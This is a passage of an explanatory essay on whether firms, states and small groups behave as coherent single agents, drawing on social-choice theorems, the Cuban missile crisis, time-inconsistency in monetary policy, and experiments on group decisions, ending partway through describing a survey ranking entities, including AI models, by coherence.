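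Millner and Heal's definition is closer to what people usually mean by keeping to a plan. On that definition the theorem is weaker but still important, since it implies that a group whose members differ in patience can't both keep to its plans and give everyone the same say each year. The partners' solution also gradually moves towards rule by one person, with the impatient partner holding 0.3 percent of the weight after ten years.

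### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Members of a firm also differ in their beliefs. For example, two owners might be considering a new plant, which will serve lorries if the town builds a bypass and the railway if it doesn't. The first owner values the lorry business at 1 and the railway business at −2, and thinks the bypass 90 percent likely, so the plant is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to this owner. The second owner values the lorry business at −2 and the railway business at 1, and thinks the bypass only 10 percent likely, so the plant is worth 0.7 to this owner too.

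If their firm averages their beliefs and, separately, their values, it puts the chance of a bypass at 50 percent and the value of either kind of business at −0.5. It therefore rejects a plant that both owners want. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, under mild conditions, a group that combines its members' beliefs in one step and their values in another can't always respect what they all prefer, unless one member dictates.

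It is less clear that the firm has made a mistake here. Both owners want the plant only because they disagree about the bypass, and they can't both be right. If they pooled their evidence and settled on 50 percent, neither would want the plant. The result is more troubling when people have already shared what they know and still disagree. Jackson and Yariv note that their own problem is similar, with years corresponding to possible events and discount factors to probabilities.

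### A coalition as a different kind of agent

Cyert and March concluded from such conflicts that groups have no goals. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed instead that a bargaining coalition is a kind of agent that expected utility theory describes badly. He calls this idea coalitional agency and applies it to companies, countries and the competing motives within one person.

Ngo starts from a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under reasonable-seeming assumptions, if people who maximize expected utility form a group that does so too, the group must maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and each values every slice equally. The group gives all the cake to whichever of them has the greater weight. If their weights are equal, the group is indifferent to who gets it, and a tiny outside incentive could decide the matter. Tossing a coin would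 be fair, but an expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have a reason to break the agreement.

Ngo therefore suggests that the members bargain over a procedure where each does best by following it honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. In a larger group, members might bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out plans and vote on values. The betting odds would serve as the group's beliefs and the votes as its goals. To avoid Arrow's theorem, the group could pick an option at random, with each option's chance proportional to its votes, although this would make its individual decisions harder to predict.

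Some readers objected that Ngo had underestimated expected utility. One argued that an Alice who valued every slice equally would agree in advance to give all the cake to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply, risking getting nothing for a good chance of getting more than twice as much. Another pointed out that members would want a deal that captures every mutual gain, and that such deals are the ones a maximizer of weighted utilities would choose, with an occasional coin toss. With more realistic preferences, the toss is usually unnecessary. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights lead to an equal split.

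Ngo replied that such deals work only between people who tell the truth and keep their word. The square-root example supports this. If Alice claims that cake means twice as much to her as it really does, the maximizer gives her 80 percent of it. If she has to cut the cake and Bob chooses a piece, exaggerating gains her nothing. Ngo's critics have the stronger argument about what an ideal deal looks like, but Ngo is describing members who can lie, like the sales manager who inflated the forecast.

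A third reader thought the construction unnecessary, because an ordinary agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would. Ngo describes the theory as vague and tentative, and nobody has yet shown that bargaining would lead to the procedure it recommends. Jan Kulveit says in *Hierarchical Agency* that any such theory should describe the whole and its members as the same type of object, so that it can represent, for instance, a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is merely a contract would not be enough, which rules out Jensen and Meckling's account of the firm.

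### The price of unity

The theorems allow a firm to act as one agent, but only if it gives something up. The simplest arrangement is a dictator. If the patient partner decides alone, the partnership always waits for the 13, and the impatient partner's wishes are ignored. A chief executive with the last word gives a company some of the same consistency, but also exposes it to one person's mistakes.

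A firm can also arrange for its members to want the same thing. It can choose partners with similar patience, or the partners can use financial markets. Suppose that in year five a bank will lend to the partners at 10 percent. The impatient partner can then borrow $11,800 against next year's $13,000, which is better than taking $10,000 now, so both partners want to wait. The economist Irving Fisher showed that owners who can freely borrow and lend at one rate will all want their firm to maximize its market value, however patient they are. This may be why a company's shareholders can agree on more than the members of a family or a town council. Borrowing doesn't help when some owners oppose closing a factory out of loyalty to the town, because they can't borrow against that loyalty.

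The remaining way to stay consistent is to pass up some deals that every member wants, as the partners do when they use a discount factor of 0.7. A company that demands the same return from every investment, whoever its owners are, may be passing up such deals without knowing it. The loss can be small. The rejected scheme would have moved $140 to and from each partner to leave each $2 better off. The theorems prove that such deals exist, but not that they come up often or are worth much.

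Many firms accept some inconsistency instead, like the factory that alternates between long runs and special orders. Unity would benefit these firms only if the reversals do more harm than a dictator's errors or the missed deals would.

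## Whether states act as single agents

The differences that divide a firm's members also divide a country's people, but a country can do less about them. Business partners who differ in patience can part ways, but a finance minister cannot choose taxpayers who all discount the future at the same rate. Most scholars of international relations still write about states much as one writes about people, saying that one state fears another, wants a port, or has learned from its last war.

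### The state as a person

This way of writing relies on the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a government as one decision maker with goals, beliefs and consistent preferences. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that the assumption is convenient because it lets scholars save their effort for the relations between states. It can also yield real conclusions without information about who is in each state's cabinet. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives the example of Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence. Two states may each have a reason to strike first if either could destroy the other's weapons by doing so, but neither has a reason if both could retaliate after any attack.

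If pressed, most of these scholars would say states are only "as if" persons. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) argues that states really are persons in at least one sense, because they have intentions of their own. He doesn't think states are conscious, and at most compares them to beehives.

Wendt argues that theories which treat states as persons work so well that it would be a miracle if states weren't really persons. He also argues that nobody has managed to translate a state's intentions into those of individuals. A state can keep a policy after every official who adopted it has gone. Officials may carry out a war that none of them wants, out of duty or fear. No individual can wage a modern war or even knows how to do all the jobs it requires, although the state as a whole does.

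Wendt accepts that a state's intentions depend on its members' intentions, so that two states whose members had identical intentions would have identical intentions too. This can't be right as it stands, because the three judges in the contract case could clear the defendant or find against them without changing their minds, depending on how they counted their votes. Wendt could repair the claim by saying that a state's intentions also depend on its constitution and procedures.

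The miracle argument is harder to repair, because it assumes that the theories work well. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is the perfect corporate agent he describes in practice. Somalia, which Wendt mentions, was for years a recognized state whose government did not control its territory. But a failed state is an easy counterexample. Allison tested the assumption that states act as single agents on a case that should have suited it perfectly, in which a few leaders spent two weeks on a single problem.

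### Three explanations of the missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy answered with a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy estimated the odds of disaster at between one in three and even.

Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game seen on a screen that shows only the moves. The moves could come from one player trying to win, from several organizations that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who argue over every move. A viewer would naturally assume the first. Allison's three models correspond to these possibilities, and his later book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), applied all of them to the Cuban missile crisis.

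The rational actor model explains an action by finding a goal that would make it sensible. The Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba, along with intermediate-range ones, which were expensive and easy to spot. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect the island, so two analysts whom Allison discusses concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to reduce America's lead in nuclear weapons. The model explains the American blockade in the same way. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers, and doing nothing would have looked weak. A blockade left the next move to Khrushchev, in waters where the American navy was far stronger.

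Other episodes are hard to explain as anyone's choice. Soviet crews at first did little to camouflage the missile sites, and they laid them out in the same pattern as at home, which helped American analysts recognize them. In Allison's organizational model, the crews were following routine, building the sites as they always had in the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide them. The American side had its own routines. Officials decided on 4 October to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but it didn't fly until the 14th, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilot should fly it.

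In the third model, policy is the outcome of bargaining among officials. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, which the military chiefs wanted. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for a blockade, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. On Allison's account, the blockade won because the people the president trusted most came to support it, and he had distrusted the military's advice since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before.

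### An unfair contest

Many readers concluded from Allison that the model of a single rational actor describes states poorly. Bendor and Hammond think Allison tested the model unfairly, because his version of it is too simple. His rational actor seems to have one goal at a time, is never uncertain, and hardly considers how its opponent will respond. But a rational Soviet Union could have wanted both to protect Cuba and to improve the nuclear balance.

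They also show that a perfectly unified state can look erratic. In their example, the United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. If either side settled on a fixed choice, the other could exploit it, so each has to choose unpredictably. The Soviet Union installs missiles with a probability of 60 percent. Both kinds of inspection are then worth 0.2 to the United States, so it can't gain by favouring either. An observer who saw the Soviet Union install missiles once and hold back another time might wrongly suspect that its government was divided.

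Bendor and Hammond object that the organizational model reverses Herbert Simon's view of routines. Simon thought routines helped people of limited ability, whereas in Allison's account they mostly hinder the president. Without routines, the navy would have had to invent a blockade on the spot. An organization can also be more reliable than its parts. The American navy had several teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile, so that only one had to finish on time.

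Bendor and Hammond object to Allison's bargaining model because a president appoints the other players and can dismiss them. Officials who argue may share a goal and differ only about how to reach it. In that case they are trying to persuade one another and have nothing to trade. Allison offers no evidence that Kennedy preferred another option and accepted the blockade as a compromise, and Bendor and Hammond conclude that he simply chose it.

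This argument is convincing about the blockade, but it gives only limited support to the view that states act as single agents. If Kennedy decided alone, the American state was coherent that week because one person made its decisions, just as a partnership is coherent when one partner decides everything.

### What the archives changed

Allison had to work largely from published sources and interviews with participants. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* describes material that governments have released since the 1980s, some of which overturns the old explanations.

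Files on Operation Mongoose, a secret American campaign against Fidel Castro's government, made the defence of Cuba a much more plausible Soviet motive. One July 1962 paper listed staging a provocation and overthrowing Castro by force as an option. McNamara said in 1989 that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion. The rational actor model had therefore produced a neat explanation from incomplete facts, and it produces a different one from the fuller record. This is a weakness of the method, because an analyst can nearly always find a goal that makes an action look sensible.

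The routine-based explanation of the exposed missile sites is also less convincing now. According to HistoryNet, Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, warned Khrushchev beforehand that the launchers would be impossible to hide among Cuba's thin palm trees, but Khrushchev went ahead.

The records also make Kennedy look more like a sole decision maker. On 27 October Robert Kennedy offered the Soviet ambassador a secret trade, in which the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. In case that failed, the president and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, arranged for the United Nations to propose the same trade publicly, and told nobody else. Afterwards Rusk told American ambassadors that there had been no deal, and McNamara told Congress the same. The American government had kept to one policy partly by misinforming many of its own members about it.

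Away from the White House, though, the crisis was more dangerous than Allison knew. Soviet submarines near the blockade line each carried a nuclear torpedo, with orders to use it if war broke out. American destroyers, unaware of the torpedoes, dropped small explosive charges to make the submarines surface. An officer on one submarine said it was like sitting in an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. On the same day that Robert Kennedy offered the trade, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles, as standard procedure required. Both leaders were trying to avoid a nuclear war, but people following ordinary routines could have started one. The archives therefore weaken Allison's bargaining model and strengthen the organizational one, at least where the danger was greatest.

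### A promise that a government will want to break

A government can also fail to carry out its own plans even when its officials follow the leader's orders. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of houses on a flood plain. A government may announce that it won't build dams to protect anyone who settles there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood, so they build the houses and get the dam.

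Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, apply the idea to inflation. Inflation does harm, but unexpected inflation can briefly raise output, for instance because firms hire more people when prices rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, one can write the government's loss as

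loss = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where *b* measures how much the government values a surprise. Once people have signed their contracts, πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation a little then adds π to the loss and takes away *b*, so the government raises it until π = *b*. People foresee this and expect *b* from the start. Nobody is surprised, output gains nothing, and the country is left with inflation of *b*. The table shows the possible results when *b* is 4 percent.

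| People expect | Government chooses | Surprise | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +4 | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | −4 | 16 |

A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0, while one that can't ends up with 4 percent inflation, the same output and a loss of 8. But if people believed the promise, the government could lower its loss to −8 by breaking it, so they don't believe it. As the last row shows, stopping inflation while everyone still expects 4 percent causes a slump, so the government can't escape by simply changing course.

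The two business partners' plans changed because they differed in patience, but this problem arises even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*. The government here has one fixed goal and pursues it without a mistake. Making it more unified wouldn't help, because it lacks a way to stop itself from acting on that goal later.

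Reputation can partly make up for this. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 4 percent inflation for a year before they trust the government again. Barro and Gordon's reasoning implies that the lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is *b*(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*), where *b* is the 4 percent and *d* is the weight the government gives next year compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, the rate is about 0.2 percent, and if *d* is 0.5, it is about 1.3 percent. For a minister who expects to lose office and cares nothing about next year, *d* is 0 and the rate is the full 4 percent.

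### Handing the decision to someone else

Many countries have adopted a different remedy, the independent central bank. The law gives control of interest rates to officials with long terms, whom ministers can't easily dismiss or instruct. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. In the model, a banker whose *b* is 1 will produce inflation of 1 percent instead of 4, with no loss of output on average. The state becomes more consistent over time by becoming less unified, since it now contains an office that the head of government can't command. In Rogoff's fuller model, however, such a banker does less to cushion output when the economy suffers a shock.

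Early evidence seemed to support the model strongly. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, as the model predicts.

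But 16 countries is a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Adam Posen argued at the time that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law itself may do little to lower inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they accounted for factors such as a country's openness to trade and its past inflation. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected to the theory itself and reported that he had never seen colleagues tempted to surprise the public with inflation.

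A central bank's legal independence can also differ from its actual independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often the central bank's governor was replaced. Turkey's central bank was independent by law when President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022, though high energy prices contributed. Independence doesn't prevent a central bank from misjudging the economy, however. Inflation also passed 9 percent that year in the United States and the euro area, whose central banks were independent.

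Central bank independence therefore probably helps where politicians respect it, but the comparisons between countries can't show how much of the low inflation it caused. A public that hates inflation would punish a minister who attacked the bank, and might have got low inflation even without an independent bank.

### Acting on what the registers show

A state that carries out its plans can still be wrong about the country it governs. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials can govern only what they can record, so states make their societies "legible" by giving people fixed surnames, measuring fields in standard units and mapping who owns them. These records leave out most of what local people know, because an official in the capital could not use a record of everything.

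Scott's first example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials who wanted a steady income from timber began to count a forest as a number of units of wood. They then replanted forests to suit the count, with straight rows of spruce of the same age and no undergrowth. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because of the rich soil the old forest had left. The second grew much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the plants, insects and rotting wood that kept the soil fertile but did not appear in the accounts. Scott puts the losses at 20 to 30 percent.

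People also change what they do to suit what the state records. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an inspector could count from the street. The count was a sensible measure of a house's size until peasants began building with fewer openings. Scott writes that the dark, airless rooms harmed their health for more than a century.

The damage grows with the state's power to act as a single agent. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, many of them along roads, where officials could reach them with schools and clinics. Farmers who had known their old land well often ended up on soil that didn't suit their crops, or too far from their fields. A government with less control over its officials, or one whose citizens could refuse, would have moved fewer people and done less damage. Scott thinks the worst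 disasters require a simplified map, great confidence in planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist it.

Scott doesn't conclude that states should stop keeping records, since nobody could trace an epidemic or run a vaccination campaign without them. But accurate records don't make a state's goals any better. In 1941 officials in occupied Amsterdam drew an accurate map of where the city's Jews lived, and the map helped the Germans deport them.

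### Where a state looks most like one agent

A state comes closest to acting as a single agent when its central bank sets interest rates. A small committee with a narrow goal chooses one number, which takes effect without thousands of officials having to carry it out. An observer who knows the inflation target and the latest figures can often predict the decision without knowing much about the members. A state can also come close in a foreign crisis, for as long as its leader attends to it. Bendor and Hammond cite a test by Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and close aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. But a president can attend to only a few matters at once, so most of what a state does must happen without this unity.

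Leaders' attention also doesn't reach everyone who acts for the state. When Kennedy heard about the plane over Siberia, he reportedly said that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. So war plans and border patrols can look coherent on paper and still lead to acts that no leader would have chosen.

Domestic policy looks least like the work of one agent when several departments share it. The American government warned its citizens from 1964 that smoking causes cancer, but it also supported the price of tobacco for farmers until 2004. An observer could have predicted both policies by knowing which committees in Congress represented tobacco districts, but not by asking what the United States wanted people to do about smoking.

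## What experiments and market data show about the consistency of groups

To learn whether groups choose more consistently than individuals, psychologists and economists compare how single people and small groups perform the same task. Most of these experiments use what Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, call "unitary" groups, whose members have to reach one decision and have no conflict over the payoffs. Such groups lack the quarrels over money and policy that divide firms and governments, so one would expect them to look unusually coherent.

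### Games that groups play more selfishly

Many of the experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, so the first player would offer almost nothing. In practice, individuals offer about 40 percent on average and often reject offers below 30 percent. According to Charness and Sutter's annotated list of experiments, *Suggested further reading*, groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did.

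Kugler and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and found the same tendency in most games. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player returns as much as they like. Groups send less than individuals. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or let it continue. Each would like to stop just before the other does, so selfish players who reason backwards from the last turn would stop at the first. Individuals stopped at the first turn in only 37 of 662 games. Groups stop earlier than individuals, so they often earn less.

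Groups also cheat more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together if both cooperate but each gains by cheating. In one experiment, a single member who wanted to cheat was enough to make the whole group cheat more than half the time. Group members can support one another's selfishness, and they expect more greed from other players than individuals do.

The pattern has exceptions. In one game, an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work. A selfish worker would do as little as possible, but groups in the worker's role who talked face to face worked harder than individuals. Kugler and colleagues also report that groups overbid more in some auctions, but Charness and Sutter list most of these differences as statistically insignificant.

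Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, likewise conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to behave as standard game theory predicts. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it may seem, because those predictions assume that players want only money. A group that offers 30 percent of the money is more selfish than a person who always offers half out of fairness, but it is not more coherent, because that person consistently pursues one stable goal.

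### Better reasoning, but not clearly more coherence

Some games test reasoning with less interference from generosity. In the beauty-contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so the best choice is 33. If they all reason this way and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0. Groups and individuals begin with similar numbers, but groups lower theirs faster over the next three rounds.

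Groups also make fewer mistakes with a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. People have to say whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85 percent of individuals chose it in early research, according to Conversable Economist, and the error rate falls when people answer in pairs or threes. Only one member has to notice the mistake, because the others can see it once someone explains it. Kugler and colleagues find that groups do best on problems of this kind, sometimes better than their best member would alone.

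Inconsistent choices are harder to spot in a discussion. A standard example is a person who prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance cut to a quarter, so no set of values for the two sums can justify both choices. Each choice looks sensible by itself, so nobody in the group has an obvious error to point out. Charness and Sutter list two studies that compared violations of expected utility theory by groups and by individuals, and neither found a systematic difference.

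Other tests of consistency give mixed results. In one study in Kugler and colleagues' review, groups were less likely than individuals to choose a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative, and larger groups made fewer such errors. In another, people chose between two job candidates, and then a third, inferior candidate was added. Such an addition should not change anyone's preference between the first two, but it often does, and it influenced groups more than individuals. Groups were also more willing to put more money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. Discussion therefore seems to make people better at finding answers they can check, but not to make their preferences much more consistent.

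### Choosing for people who differ in patience

Jackson and Yariv proved that groups whose members differ in patience tend to be inconsistent over time. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they tested how people choose on behalf of such a group. Three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

The 60 participants at a laboratory in California each chose payments for a group of three. Another participant then received what one of the three members would get. The experimenters assigned each member a discount factor and showed the chooser what every option would be worth to each member, so nobody had to wait for money. The table gives two of these choices, in which the first two members have discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9.

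| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who adds up the payoffs will choose the 105 over the 160 when the 105 is available immediately, but the 160 when both payments come one period later. More than a third of the participants made this switch.

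The switch doesn't require weakness of will, since participants made both choices in one sitting and, in the main sessions, compared sums of money rather than dates. Jackson and Yariv estimate that just under a third of them simply maximized the total, while the rest also disliked unequal payoffs. The experiment gives good evidence that people who try to serve everyone's interests will choose as the theory predicts, but it can't show whether a real group, whose members argue and vote, would abandon a plan.

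In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon let groups decide for themselves. They invited 60 people at the University of Rennes to three sessions, four weeks apart. Participants stated, for example, what sum in four weeks would be as good as €100 in eight weeks. At the next session, when the earlier date was only a day away, they answered the question again. Someone who first said €90 and then €80 had become less patient as the payment dates approached.

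The participants answered such questions both alone and in 12 groups of five. The groups' choices involved €500, which the members would share equally. Each group first held four straw polls, in which members saw one another's answers without names. It then took a final vote, and the middle answer became the group's decision. Pettit recommends a similar straw vote to judges whose majority views conflict.

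Ten of the 12 groups, but only 30 percent of individuals, were patient, meaning that in most decisions they would not accept less than the full €500 to get it sooner. From one session to the next, the groups' answers about the same dates changed by less than 1 percent on average and the individuals' by 2 to 3 percent, which is still a small change. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also calculated what a planner would have chosen by combining the members' private answers, and these choices were about as inconsistent as the individuals' own.

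This last result explains how the Rennes groups could be consistent when Jackson and Yariv's participants were not. The same members chose inconsistently when a planner combined their answers but consistently when they voted after seeing one another's opinions. Impatient members lost out under voting, as the theorem would lead one to expect. The group's decision was more patient than the member's own in 54 percent of cases and less patient in 8 percent. No impatient participant got their own way in more than four of the six decisions.

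The groups' task was also fairly easy. A group that always demands the full €500 can't contradict itself, and a round number is an obvious choice. There were only twelve groups, and people who turn up to three sessions over eight weeks may be better than most at keeping to plans.

### A plan to work next week

Putting off work is a stronger temptation than taking money a few weeks sooner. In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) studied 425 female community health workers in Pakistan, whose job includes visiting households to collect data on family planning. The workers divided visits between a day one week away and a day two weeks away. When the first day arrived, they chose again. They knew the experimenters would pick one of their 30 decisions and hold them to it.

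When the day came, individuals assigned it about 9 percent fewer visits than they had planned a week earlier, and random pairs of workers assigned it 13 percent fewer. The difference is modest, but it goes against the idea that a partner keeps people to their plans. How biased a pair was towards the present depended mostly on the more biased of the two.

In Rennes, by contrast, the patient members usually prevailed. Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021), in *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups*, also found that groups of three were more patient than individuals, and traced this to having at least one member who stood to gain a lot by waiting. Perhaps members who want to wait for money can give the others a good reason, whereas a suggestion to do less work today needs no argument. Pairs also have no middle member to settle a disagreement. The studies differ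 in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

The Pakistani experiment comes closest to testing what people usually mean by keeping to a plan, because the participants were already facing the work when they chose again. It suggests that putting people together isn't enough to make them consistent over time. The Rennes groups had a procedure that let members see each other's positions and adjust their own before the vote counted.

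### When most members start out wrong

A procedure that leads members to agree can lead them to agree on a mistake. In 1938 the psychologist Robert Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then discuss them in groups. Collins's *Group decision making* reports that when most members had the right answer at the start, the group ended with it 79 percent of the time. When most had a wrong answer, the group found the right one 44 percent of the time.

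Overall, the groups were right 66 percent of the time, while a simple majority vote without discussion would have been right 62 percent of the time. Out of every 100 questions, discussion changed about 13 of the majority's 62 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 17 of its 38 wrong answers. If these rates were the same for all questions, discussion would help only where fewer than about 68 percent of majorities started out right. The rates probably differ between questions, since a wrong majority is easier to persuade when someone can demonstrate the answer.

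Discussion works badly when group members hold different pieces of the evidence. Collins describes an experiment in which groups chose among candidates for president of a student government. When every member had all the information, the groups picked the best candidate 83 percent of the time. When the experimenters divided the information so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, the groups rarely chose the best one, though the members together still had all the information. People tend to repeat what everyone already knows. In a study of over 500 mock jury trials, the researchers never saw a juror volunteer a fact that went against their preferred verdict.

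The best-known account of how groups go wrong is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group stop criticizing one another's ideas to avoid conflict. Kugler and colleagues find little experimental support for it, especially for the claim that it leads to worse decisions. There is much better evidence that discussion makes people's existing attitudes more extreme. A group whose members slightly favour a tough policy may therefore strongly favour it after a meeting.

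*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examined whether groups correct biases that can make war more likely. People tend to think less of a peace proposal if a rival made it, to take a rival's harmful acts as deliberate, and to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. In three large experiments, groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or its members decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than groups whose members were alike.

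Most members of a group are likely to share these biases, so their errors are correlated. Kertzer applied the finding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), and doubted that more deliberation would have made the Russian government less willing to take risks after its early failures. The experiments did not include the staff, intelligence reports and years of experience that a foreign ministry can draw on. Those might help, but they can also introduce new mistakes, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis.

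### Firms with money at stake

Laboratory groups usually form for an hour and play for small sums. A firm that sells the same thing every day has more reason to learn, and economists can sometimes compare its choices with the most profitable ones.

In the Texas electricity market, firms submitted hourly schedules stating how much power they would supply at each price. In a 2008 article, the economists Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used data on the firms' costs to calculate profit-maximizing schedules and compared them with the real ones. Firms with a lot at stake came close to maximizing profit. Small firms often asked for too much, which left power unsold that they could have sold at a profit. Suppose a plant can produce a unit of power for $30 and its owner asks for $70. If the market price is $45, the plant stands idle and the owner misses out on a profit of $15 per unit.

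A large firm can afford skilled traders, because a small improvement in its bids is worth a lot of money. In 2019 Hortaçsu and Puller, with Fernando Luco and Ting Zhu, found that larger firms and firms whose managers had more relevant education made more sophisticated bids. They calculated that a merger could make the market more efficient if it put better bidders in charge of a small firm's plants, even though it would leave fewer competitors. This is some of the best evidence that organizations can become more rational by paying for expertise. But bidding is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, and a few specialists can do it without much help from the rest of the firm.

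High stakes don't always lead groups to make good choices. In 2006 the economist David Romer studied fourth downs in American professional football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can try again or kick. If it tries and fails, the other team gets the ball on the spot. Using data from three seasons, Romer estimated which choice gave the team the better chance of winning. By his estimates, trying again was better in 1,068 cases, but teams kicked in 959 of them. Kicking was better in 1,604 cases, and teams tried again in only nine of them. Romer estimated that better choices would have won a team about one more game every three seasons.

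These teams were consistent because they almost always kicked. An observer could have predicted most of their choices by assuming that coaches wanted to avoid blame for a failed gamble, though the coaches may have misjudged the odds. The statistician Michael Lopez later argued that studies like Romer's may exaggerate the mistake, because the official records round the distance a team still has to cover. Teams have nevertheless become much bolder on fourth downs since the late 2010s, as more of them hired analysts, so a whole industry can correct an error it has made for years.

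Retail chains show that uniform behaviour can be expensive. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow examined prices at 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general stores. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their branches, although customers in poor neighbourhoods react more strongly to prices than customers in rich ones. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain lost about $16 million a year in profit by not setting the most profitable prices for each branch.

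A chain that charges uniform prices looks coherent to a shopper who visits ten of its branches. Its aims may be coherent too, if it wants a reputation for fair prices or wants to avoid the cost of working out thousands of local ones. People in the industry cited both concern for the brand and inertia as reasons for uniform pricing. R. Andrew Butters, Daniel Sacks and Boyoung Seo found in 2022 that chains do raise local prices when local costs rise, for example because of a product tax. Chains seem to respond more to costs, which appear in their accounts, than to differences among customers, which someone would have to estimate.

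Market data test whether firms maximize profit. This is a stricter test than coherence, because a coherent firm can fail it by steadily pursuing something else, as Wells Fargo's largest unit did. The data also leave out many of the worst cases, because firms that bid or price badly enough go out of business.

### A ranking of sixty organizations, animals and machines

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people how coherent various organizations seemed. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that a very intelligent AI would be coherent and suspected that intelligence makes things less coherent, since humans are the cleverest animals and also "total hot messes".

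Fourteen people trained in neuroscience or machine learning took part. Four of them made lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, ranked the 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed set of goals. No one ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

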